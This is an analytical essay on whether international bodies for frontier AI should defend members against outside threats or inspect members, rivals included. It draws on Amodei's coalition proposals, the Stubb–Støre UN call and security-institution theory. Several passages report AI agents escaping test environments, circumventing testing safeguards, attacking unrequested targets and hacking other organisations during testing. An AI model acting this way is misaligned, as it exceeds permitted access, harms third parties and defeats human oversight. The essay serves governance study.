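# International bodies for frontier AI: defending against outside threats or policing members' conduct

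## What it means for a mandate to face outward or inward

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. An international body for frontier AI is an organisation through which governments jointly manage the dangers. A body with an outward-facing mandate protects its members from states, groups or AI systems outside the membership, for instance by helping a member whose power grid comes under AI-enabled attack. An inward-facing mandate is to make the members keep agreed rules towards one another, such as a promise to train no system above a certain size without testing it first. A single body can hold both mandates, but governments and researchers disagree about which should come first.

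The frontier moves quickly, so any rule about it needs a dividing line. One candidate is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a compute threshold in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), the plan would require third-party tests of every model above the threshold. Governments could block or reverse a release if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. A compute threshold measures what went into a system, which is only a rough guide to what the system can do.

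### What a mandate contains

A mandate is the tasks and powers that member states give an international body, together with the limits they set on them. The political scientist John Duffield, in *International Security Institutions*, observed that even organisations with their own staff and budgets mostly rest on rules that define their roles, functions, authority and capabilities. For a frontier AI body, those rules have to settle its task, its powers, whose conduct it may examine or restrict, and what it may not touch. Suppose the task is to keep training runs under an agreed size. The body could be allowed only to collect reports, or also to inspect data centres and order a run halted. Its rules could cover only governments, or companies as well. They could exempt military systems, or require a vote of the members before inspectors travel.

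Much of the argument about powers concerns verification and enforcement. Verification means checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence whether a state is doing what it promised. Enforcement means penalising a state for breaking a rule, or withholding a benefit from it. Duffield supports giving verification to an international body because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, get into facilities that would probably stay closed to officials from a single rival country. He describes several possible consequences of a breach: other states may stop cooperating, impose sanctions, or grow reluctant to deal with the violator on unrelated matters. A body can have verification without enforcement, but the reverse is hard to imagine because the members would not know whom to penalise.

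Proposals for international AI bodies often list a body's tasks without specifying its powers. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. These thresholds are based on what a system can do, whereas Amodei's is based on compute. The signatories don't say whether inspectors could enter a data centre against a government's wishes, or what the convened states could do to a country that had crossed a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the 22 signatories created no agency, fixed no thresholds and set up no mandatory tests. The United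 States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

Deciding whom a mandate applies to is especially awkward for AI, because private companies build most frontier systems while treaties bind states. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. In most designs, an inward-facing body would oversee laboratories through their governments, which promise the other members to control what happens on their territory.

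A body's function does not determine whether its mandate faces inward or outward. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposed bodies into seven models by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits. It puts bans, moratoria, and export-control lists together under the enforcement model. That makes sense in a classification by function, since they all restrict a dangerous technology. But a ban restricts the members' own conduct, while an export-control list keeps goods from others, so distinguishing them requires a different set of categories.

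### Duffield's two distinctions

Duffield wrote about security institutions in general, by which he meant fairly formal sets of rules that states negotiate and endorse. He classified them first by purpose. Inclusive institutions mainly make their participants safer from one another, while exclusive institutions mainly protect participants from non-members they see as actual or potential physical threats, by influencing what those non-members do, intend or are able to do.

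The terms are slightly misleading, because an inclusive institution in this sense need not be large. The SALT agreements, which capped strategic nuclear arms, had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. They count as inclusive because the two states that feared each other both belonged to them. "Inward-facing" and "outward-facing" describe the same distinction and are less likely to confuse.

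Duffield's other distinction concerns the kind of rule at an institution's core. An operative rule applies all the time, so at any moment a state is either keeping it or not. A contingent rule sets out what members must do if a stated event occurs, such as an attack, which may never happen and which members usually hope the rule will prevent. An operative rule is judged mainly by whether members comply, whereas a contingent rule, he argues, is judged by whether the prospect of compliance changes other states' behaviour enough that nobody ever has to invoke it. It is therefore hard to tell whether a defence pact that has never been used has worked perfectly or has never mattered.

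Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells. The table puts one historical example in each, with an imagined rule for frontier AI beside it.

| | Inward-facing (Duffield's "inclusive") | Outward-facing (Duffield's "exclusive") |
|---|---|---|
| **Operative rule** | Arms control: SALT. *AI rule:* no member allows a training run above a compute ceiling. | Export control: CoCom. *AI rule:* no member sells advanced chips to listed non-members. |
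| **Contingent rule** | Collective security: the League of Nations. *AI rule:* if a member breaks the ceiling, the others jointly cut off its chip supply. | Alliance: NATO. *AI rule:* if an outsider attacks a member with AI, the others help to defend it. |

The compute ceiling is the simplest case of an inward-facing mandate. At any moment a member is either above or below it, and the other members benefit when that member stays below. The chip embargo also applies continuously, but it targets states outside the group. The United States and its allies used CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Export Controls) this way during the Cold War to keep strategic materials from the Soviet bloc. Amodei wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries.

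Joint action against a member that exceeds the training ceiling fits the category of collective security less neatly. In a collective security system, members promise to act together against any one of them that commits aggression, and exceeding a training ceiling is not aggression in the ordinary sense. The rule for joint action could also be seen as just a penalty clause attached to the ceiling. Duffield considered a similar objection, that collective security systems are merely auxiliary sanctions regimes, and replied that the rule against an act and the rule for responding to it need not be formally connected and may develop separately. For example, a regional group could enforce universal principles of international law. Similarly, a broad UN agency could set the AI ceiling while a smaller group of chip-producing states agreed to punish breaches.

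The fourth rule is collective defence, a promise among members to help one another against an outside attacker. Amodei's version includes AI-led cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and shared intelligence collection. He wants the coalition to ensure that enough of these exist before an attack, and that preparation is an operative duty. Duffield notes that alliances contain many such peacetime rules, and he treats them as supporting the promise of wartime help.

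Lawyers make the same distinction under other names. Dinstein (2005), in *Collective security*, a chapter of his treatise *War, Aggression and Self-Defence*, calls a collective security treaty "introverted" because it guards against a future aggressor from among the parties, and a collective self-defence treaty "extroverted" because it envisages aggression from outside the system. Under both, states that are not the direct victims may use force, and perhaps must. Dinstein adds that states use self-defence at their own discretion, singly or in a group, whereas collective security depends on an authoritative decision by an organ of the international community. For AI, this means that allies could each judge for themselves whether an outside attack had taken place and what help to send. To punish a member jointly, they would need some recognised body to find that the member had broken the rule,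 and the accused government would presumably dispute the finding.

A quick way to classify a rule is to ask whether it would still have a purpose if every non-member disappeared. The chip embargo and the promise of mutual help would not, so they face outward. The compute ceiling and the sanctions behind it face inward, because they would still constrain members.

### Threats, risks and the laboratory accident

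The dangers discussed so far come from actors who mean harm or seek an advantage. Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane consider a broader range in a 1999 essay, which Keohane reprinted in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). They define a threat as existing when an actor can harm the security of others and its potential targets believe it intends to. If either condition is missing, states may still have a security problem, which Wallander and Keohane call a risk. Their main example is the security dilemma, in which two states with purely defensive aims each arm for safety, each takes the other's weapons as a sign of hostility, and both end up less safe.

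The distinction matters for design because threats and risks need different remedies. Members facing a threat need rules and procedures for identifying the danger and retaliating effectively, while members facing risks need ways to give and obtain information and to manage disputes before fear escalates.

A laboratory in a member country might train a system that escapes its test environment and damages networks in other member countries. In a text published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders who signed it wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In the hypothetical accident, the system can clearly do harm, but neither the laboratory nor its government intends any, so it is a risk in Wallander and Keohane's sense, and it arises inside the membership. A promise to retaliate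 against attackers does little to address it. Penalties could still discourage carelessness, but the other members would first want to know what the laboratory was doing and how well it had secured its systems.

Applying the concept to AI calls for some caution because it stretches the concept beyond its original scope. Wallander and Keohane tied security to the use of military force and its political effects. Duffield's definition is narrower, covering only intentional, politically motivated violence across borders, so it excludes pure accidents. The test of intent applies to AI well enough, but the historical record of security institutions applies less reliably because it is about armies and weapons.

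An accident can also become the kind of case they did have in mind, because their definition of a threat depends on what the potential target perceives. A government whose networks fail after a foreign model escapes may be unable to tell an accident from an attack, and if it concludes that the other state acted deliberately, it will respond as it would to an attack. Reporting incidents promptly would help keep a risk from becoming a perceived threat. An AI system that pursues harmful ends of its own is harder to classify. It might have the capability and something like the intention to cause harm, but the theory was written for states, which negotiate, fear retaliation and join institutions.

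Wallander and Keohane expected exclusive coalitions to suit threats, because allies can pool their strength and signal resolve, and inclusive ones to suit risks, because the states most likely to fight each other can exchange information. An alliance that responds to a risk may deepen the suspicions it was supposed to calm. If an inclusive body faces a real aggressor among its own members, the aggressor may use the body's procedures to obscure, delay or veto action. The essay supports these claims with argument and historical illustration, and acknowledges that it does not test them.

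If Wallander and Keohane are right, an inward-facing AI body would find it easy to deal with laboratory accidents and hard to deal with a member that secretly exceeds the compute ceiling to get ahead. They classify situations where one party can cheat and exploit the other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as involving threats. Such a member would therefore be a threat inside an inclusive institution, which is the combination they trust least.

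Their use of "inclusive" also differs slightly from Duffield's. They ask whether the states that could cause the trouble are inside the coalition, while he asks whom the institution is meant to protect its participants from. The answers usually agree, but they differ for a small club of friendly democracies that inspect one another's laboratories and leave China out. This club faces inward by Duffield's test, since its rules protect members from one another's mistakes, yet it excludes a state that its members may regard as a principal danger.

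### Why the types mix

Duffield calls his four cells ideal types and warns that actual institutions may fall into two or more of them. Export control is the clearest example. It has an outward-facing aim, limiting the military capabilities of outsiders, but every obligation falls on the participants, whose firms have to forgo sales. If one member lets its chipmaker sell to the target through a third country, the target gets the chips and the other members have given up revenue for nothing. The group therefore needs the tools of an inward-facing body: a common list of controlled goods, a way to see what each member exports, and a response when a member cheats.

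The same measure can work in both directions. NATO had to deter the Soviet Union and also reassure its members about a rearmed West Germany. Wallander and Keohane point out that allied troops on German soil made the defence against a Soviet attack more credible and also severely constrained any independent German military options. They call institutions that serve both purposes hybrids. A shared register of advanced chips could do the same for AI, since the records used to detect smuggling to an outsider might also show that a member had assembled enough hardware for a forbidden training run.

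Amodei's proposed coalition is a hybrid. Chip denial and mutual defence face outward, but members would also coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and would have to reject AI-powered repression and maintain safeguards against it at home. He adds that each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs", which seems to rule out a central authority that could compel a member. That would leave membership conditions, which set out what a state must do or accept to join a body or stay in it, as the way to police members' conduct. Because one body can have rules of both kinds, it makes sense to classify each rule separately and the body as a whole by its main purpose.

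Whether a mandate faces outward or inward also affects how hard a body is to set up. States often hesitate over agreements that would benefit everyone, because a partner who gains more could later use the advantage against them. Duffield argues that this worry is likely to be weaker among allies than among adversaries, and that a common enemy can override it. He adds that it need not prevent agreement even among adversaries, since some measures, such as limits on military exercises, can make everyone safer without shifting relative power. A compute ceiling probably would shift relative power, because it would bind the leading state first.

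There are four views on which task a frontier AI body should take on first. Advocates of a defensive coalition, such as Amodei, want like-minded democracies to organise against outside dangers and to draw in other countries by making membership valuable. Advocates of inspection want a body that checks its own members, including rivals. Stubb and Støre's proposal for an institution to set standards and enable verification comes closest to this. Others want rivals to unite against a shared danger, such as an AI system that has escaped everyone's control, as hostile states have sometimes allied against a common enemy. Supporters of a body without enforcement powers would rely on shared information and voluntary pledges, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the pledge and that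 the French group CeSIA considers it toothless.

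## The case for a defensive coalition of like-minded states

Supporters of a defensive coalition worry most about who will hold the strongest AI. They argue that if a hostile government gets it first, rules about safe training will achieve little, because that government could ignore them with few consequences. They conclude that friendly states should organise among themselves before trying to bind their rivals. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives such a coalition six functions, only some of them defensive.

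### The six functions

Supply chain controls, including the chip embargo, are aimed at states outside the coalition. Amodei credits American export controls with a large part of the US lead over China. He wants Congress to tighten them and allied governments to consider similar laws.

Mutual defence is also directed at outside threats. Members would defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI", which seems to cover more than AI-enabled attacks. A member facing an ordinary invasion could presumably ask for AI-powered drones, for example. Peacetime preparations would include factories, research capacity and classified computing as well as weapons.

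The coordinated risk rules bind members. They would extend to other countries the testing regime that Amodei wants for the United States, which Anthropic set out in a separate framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the regime would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Amodei gives modest reasons for coordinating such rules across borders. Companies could comply with compatible standards, and regulators could learn from each other. He doesn't propose that members inspect one another. This function also addresses outside threats,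 since he wants police and intelligence agencies to work together against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.

The rule against AI-powered repression binds members too. For the United States, Amodei suggests having courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, banning fully autonomous weapons at home, and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. These rules protect a member's own citizens more than they protect the other members, which is unusual for rules on members' conduct. The other members still have a stake in them, because they would have supplied the chips if a partner's government used AI to keep itself in power permanently.

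The last two functions are sharing AI's benefits and macroeconomic cooperation. Members might harmonise their approval of new medicines so that AI-designed drugs reach patients sooner, or coordinate economic support if job losses in one country start to hurt another. Neither function defends against outsiders or polices members, and both would make sense even if there were no outsiders. The shared benefits matter to the mandate mainly because they give states a reason to join.

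On paper, the coalition is less purely defensive than The Decoder's description of like-minded democracies "walling themselves off" suggests. But it has more concrete tools for its outward-facing functions than for binding its members. Export-control bills are already before Congress, and governments know how to buy drones and data centres. To bind members, Amodei relies on national law and the conditions for entry. He describes no procedure for dealing with a member that meets the standards when it joins and later drops them.

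### The 2024 proposal

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a narrower coalition than Amodei's, eighteen months earlier. The two proposals aren't fully independent, since Amodei thanks two of the 2024 essay's four writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his drafts.

They have in mind attacks by "the worst people and governments in the world", armed with the most advanced models possible. They also worry about ordinary misuse of commercial products, but they think governments are less ready for a hostile state that builds AI in ways no Western company has tried, perhaps with military or criminal data that no company holds. Non-state groups might do the same. They also list the loss of control over a highly capable model, a danger that involves no attacker.

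The partners' main joint task would be to find out what such enemies could do. Their evaluators would push advanced models to do dangerous things, and would probably have to train some models specifically to be capable of harm. Zelikow and colleagues compare this with vaccine research, where scientists have to handle the pathogen they want to defeat. The results would guide countermeasures and help intelligence agencies recognize signs that somebody else is building the same thing. Companies are unlikely to do this work on their own, because it earns nothing and depends partly on classified information.

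A programme like this would be dangerous, so the essay calls for governments to regulate its safety and security as they do research into extreme biohazards. Even a partnership aimed only at outside threats would therefore need some oversight of its own members, because a partner with careless security could lose a deliberately harmful model to the outsiders it was formed to defend against.

Zelikow and colleagues otherwise keep the two kinds of mandate separate. They say the partnership should leave regulation of the AI industry to national governments and stay at arm's length from the regulators. Amodei's coalition would coordinate both regulation and defence.

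They also divide membership into circles. The smallest does the secret defence work and grows out of cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They would not automatically extend it to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A larger circle could consist of compute suppliers, since the hardware supply chain outside China runs mainly through the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. In one version, which they consider without endorsing, leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accepted safeguards on their own AI activity. China could join a broad suppliers' group if it set up a safety institute. The widest circle is for scientific exchange and already includes China.

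The circles let the United States treat China as a possible attacker in one setting and a participant in another. Amodei's June proposal has one coalition with one set of standards, so a state is either a member or not.

### The argument step by step

The case rests on four claims: that advanced AI gives decisive power, that hostile states won't keep promises nobody can check, that trusted partners can act quickly, and that a strong coalition attracts new members.

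Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, and others to weapons research and intelligence. He suggests that a country with this resource could face a rival three years behind as American Marines of the Second World War would face medieval swordsmen. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, how long it would have to last, and why energy, manufacturing, logistics and alliances should stop mattering. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

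The present gap between American and Chinese laboratories is much smaller than the three years in Amodei's example. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter analysis from late 2026, puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or copying proven techniques. On those figures, even a coalition that prevented all of this would have a lead less than half as long as Amodei's. He could reply that a gap of months will matter more as AI speeds up AI research. That may be true, but his argument would then depend on a forecast of that acceleration.

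Zelikow and colleagues rely on a weaker premise. They take no position on whether AI will soon exceed human abilities across the board. They argue that governments don't know what an enemy could do with advanced AI and should find out before an enemy shows them. Bauschard's questions barely weaken that argument. It supports joint threat evaluation and countermeasures well, but gives less support to an embargo.

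The claim about promises draws on the history of arms control. Zelikow and colleagues say that past successes depended on each side understanding the other's strategic needs and on both sides agreeing which checks were practical. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. Companies still hold the AI capabilities, and in 2024 governments had not seriously evaluated how an adversary might use them.

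Ryan opposes a closed coalition but gives another example in its favor, and notes that Amodei omits this argument. Negotiators spent about a decade on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early. The example also complicates the case for a coalition, because a democracy rejected the draft. The argument also applies only to promises that nobody can check. Whether a rival could hide a forbidden training run is a technical question that a general distrust of hostile governments doesn't settle.

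The evidence on speed is mixed. By the end of 2024 the American and British institutes, then little more than a year old, had signed a cooperation agreement and begun testing unreleased models from three leading companies. That is fast by the standards of arms control. But this was cooperation on testing, and sharing the most valuable technology has been harder, even among close allies. Zelikow and colleagues recall that the wartime nuclear partnership between the same two countries broke down before the governments repaired it, and that the Eisenhower administration moved towards sharing nuclear technology with allies before the Kennedy administration retreated. Something similar happened in June 2026, when, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a letter from the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amodei himself complains that legislation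 takes years, and a coalition that needs matching laws in several countries would have to wait for each legislature to act.

The remaining option is to attract members. Amodei wants to make membership as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out clear. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, and if it doesn't, he expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" the governments that remain committed to repression. Attracting members this way depends on outsiders lacking a good alternative. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that most Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models for free, and that these models are popular around the world, including in the United States. A country that stayed out could use them and be about half a year behind the frontier, which may be good enough for a health ministry or a bank. It would have more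 trouble getting hardware. The same source puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so a country that wants large data centres has a much stronger reason to join than one that only wants to use good models.

Whether the coalition attracts other states also depends on how the excluded states respond. Bauschard asks what China would do if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's June essay doesn't address this, but a state that expects others to contain it has reasons to build its own supply chain and bloc.

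### Ryan's objection, and the open door

Ryan mainly objects that the dangers Amodei describes would cross the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people in member and non-member states alike. He argues that a body needs verification and legitimacy to manage such risks, and that a closed group of democracies would struggle to get either. Its members could inspect friendly laboratories but not the ones they fear, and the states left outside would have had no part in writing the rules they were expected to follow.

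Ryan particularly criticises Amodei's plan for treating developing countries as recipients of benefits. Many of them have hospitals with little spare capacity, poorly defended infrastructure and economies that depend on a few digital platforms, so they are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. He would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He would also have the UN General Assembly begin work on verification before the next big jump in capability. The power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems would go to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. He points out that the nuclear age produced not only alliances but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, which were meant for rivals as well as friends.

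Amodei had already answered this objection in the essay Ryan criticises. His coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies, which he expects to join readily, and then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Ryan acknowledges this but argues that universal participation, which he calls a long-term aspiration in Amodei's plan, should be a principle of the design.

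Widening the membership would improve the coalition's visibility only slowly. If the friendliest states join first, the most worrying laboratories would come into view last or never. Until then the coalition would have to rely on intelligence, which doesn't need the other side's consent. The threat research that Zelikow and colleagues propose would help agencies know what to look for, but intelligence would still reveal less than on-site inspection.

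Ryan's objection about legitimacy is strong against some of the coalition's functions and weak against others. A defence pact imposes no rules on outsiders, so it doesn't need their approval. An embargo restricts what outsiders can buy, but it works without their cooperation as long as the suppliers all keep to it. But the risk rules work better the more countries adopt them, and governments may resent standards they didn't help write. Amodei could answer much of this objection by giving new members a vote on revising the standards, but he doesn't say whether they would get one.

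The rule against repression makes membership harder to obtain than it first appears. A government could accept every test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and still fail to qualify because of how it monitors its own citizens. A developing democracy might find that condition easy to accept, but China, whose participation in the safety rules would matter most, would have to change how it governs. Zelikow and colleagues ask less of states in the outer circle, where China would need only a safety institute.

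### What changed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow how fast they improve AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He was persuaded because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and would have to allow for how hard it is to verify the other side's compliance.

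In June Amodei had said that an authoritarian state could either meet the coalition's standards and join, or stay out and face containment. The September step adds an agreement between governments that remain rivals. He does not say that Beijing must give up repression first. He also says that the steps need not happen in strict order, so talks with China could begin before the democracies had finished organising.

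A pacing agreement would also differ in subject, because it would restrain the parties' own AI development. If the United States and China both joined one, it would therefore be directed at its own members, as SALT was.

Amodei's summary of the step names no institution, inspectors or penalties, and the phrases "attempt" and "to the extent this is possible" commit governments to very little. He also keeps the embargo. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the September essay backed limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the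 line on export controls". He still rejected a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building the technology first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, names three chip-control bills that the November essay supports. The core of the June plan, which is directed at outside states, therefore survives alongside a possible deal between rivals.

The two parts conflict over the American lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes Amodei's admission that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down. She also reports that President Trump opposes slowing at all, which is a serious obstacle for a coalition that the United States would have to lead. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the trade-off. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months of testing, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from them,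 and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the democracies could slow down without China's agreement, and the third step becomes less urgent as a way to protect their lead. It would still matter for accidents in Chinese laboratories, which American restraint cannot prevent.

Commentators also disagree about whether an embargo would help or hurt the chances of a safety agreement. Anthropic, in a set of scenarios for 2028, argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its advantage in compute. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci replied that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary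 made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though he conceded that it did not cover political leaders. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the September essay an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance. Chinese readers also have a commercial reason for suspicion, since Amodei's company competes with the firms the embargo would weaken. An analysis from Fudan University focuses partly on the business interests behind the June essay.

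Neither side has much direct evidence. Anthropic offers a scenario, and Falcucci relies on a study of public opinion. The closest thing to a test so far is the hotline for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, which Amodei welcomed. It suggests that rivalry over chips doesn't rule out every safety arrangement, but it doesn't require either government to slow down or allow laboratory inspections.

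## The case for a body that inspects its own members, rivals included

The hotline gives Washington and Beijing a way to talk after an AI accident. Supporters of an inward-facing body also want governments to be able to inspect the work that causes accidents. Developers largely determine how dangerous a frontier system is by choosing its size, how long to test it, how tightly to contain it during tests and how well to guard it against theft. Every government with a leading laboratory has some reason to let that laboratory cut corners, because caution takes time and a rival may be less cautious.

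Such a government may still prefer a world in which everybody is careful. But it can't tell whether the others are being careful, because a rival that meant to cheat would make the same promises as one that didn't. Inspectors who report to all the members could tell it whether the others are keeping their promises. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) says monitoring would reassure states both that others are not exploiting them by cheating and that insecure development abroad is not threatening their security. The second reassurance matters even to a country with no frontier laboratory, because an escaped system or a stolen model could harm it too.

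Inspection is harder to justify when a government would happily cheat while everyone else kept the rules, the situation Wallander and Keohane expected inclusive bodies to handle badly. But it can still help. Suppose the government gains *g* from each month of undetected cheating. Once the others find out, they resume their own training, and the government loses *L* from the collapse of the agreement. Cheating for *m* months then benefits the government only if *g* × *m* is greater than *L*. Inspectors make *m* smaller. They don't have to catch a breach on its first day, and nobody has to impose sanctions, provided the government values the agreement and the others can catch up.

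Inspection fails if a lead of a few weeks is decisive, because then *g* is enormous, or if a government sees no value in the agreement and so has nothing to lose by breaking it. The argument is therefore weakest if, as Amodei assumed in June, an AI lead could bring overwhelming military power. But his example was a lead of three years, and inspectors who took three months to discover a forbidden training run would still have prevented a lead that long.

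### The Stubb and Støre call

Stubb and Støre launched their call at United Nations headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. A News reports that Støre said the initiative arose from concerns AI companies' own representatives had raised about increasingly capable systems. The text, on the Finnish president's website, makes separate demands of companies, governments and the UN's member states.

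The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before they deploy a model and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluation they can trust. They include this last demand because they worry that stronger oversight could make the benefits of AI more unequal between countries.

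The call is vague about what the proposed UN institution would do. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or supplying methods for states to check one another. Some press reports make the proposal sound firmer. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but the signatories did not commit to either.

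The institution would also convene states when a system crossed a capability threshold. This is a contingent rule in Duffield's sense, and somebody would first have to establish that the threshold had been crossed. A laboratory that never tested for a dangerous capability, or that kept the result to itself, would never trigger a meeting. Convening therefore depends on the other demands, especially the demand for outside evaluators with real access.

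The signatories want the institution to build on existing international mechanisms. One candidate is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which had just released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), the UN Secretary-General welcomed both the brief and the call, and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to work with the panel. A scientific panel can help governments agree on what counts as dangerous, but this one has no inspectors, so verification would need a new body or a much larger mandate for an existing one.

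Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland accounts for two, its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The other European signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Ireland. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed. This group is much more varied than the aligned democracies with which Amodei would begin. But of the six places that Zelikow and colleagues identified as the core of the hardware supply chain outside China, only the Netherlands was on the list.

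The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the initiative on 28 October, though attending a meeting commits a government to less than signing does. Afterwards Støre said there had been a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* adds that experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister used the meeting to raise disinformation and military uses of AI, neither of which the September text mentions. A larger group may find it harder to keep the mandate narrow.

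### OpenAI's proposal and the scientists' letter

In June 2026 OpenAI had already asked for an international organisation with a more drastic purpose. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted the organisation to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. The September signatories did not openly suggest a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

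To coordinate a slowdown, a body would need an agreed trigger, a way to make the decision, and a way to verify that laboratories in every country had slowed. Companies would also give up more by obeying an order to slow down than by sharing test results. A company that slows down while a competitor secretly carries on may never catch up, so mutual inspection matters most for this kind of rule.

Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they hoped to have such systems doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Anthropic had said the week before that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible. Both companies asked for an outside means of slowing development while continuing to compete, which is roughly what one would expect if both wanted restraint and neither trusted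 the other. But they gave up nothing by asking while no such organisation existed. Gizmodo notes that both companies were expected to list their shares that year, which raised concerns that duties to shareholders would outweigh safety. The statements show that both companies see the problem, but are weak evidence of what either would accept from an inspector.

In October about 400 scientists signed an open letter on containment standards and an incident registry. Containment means keeping a system inside the environment where its developers train or test it. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. A rule that requires more testing before deployment but sets no containment standards could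 lead to more such incidents.

A registry would let laboratories learn from one another's failures and give governments a common record. Inspectors could also check a company's entries against its internal logs. Without inspectors, a registry would depend on companies to report their own embarrassing failures, and the careless or secretive ones would probably report least.

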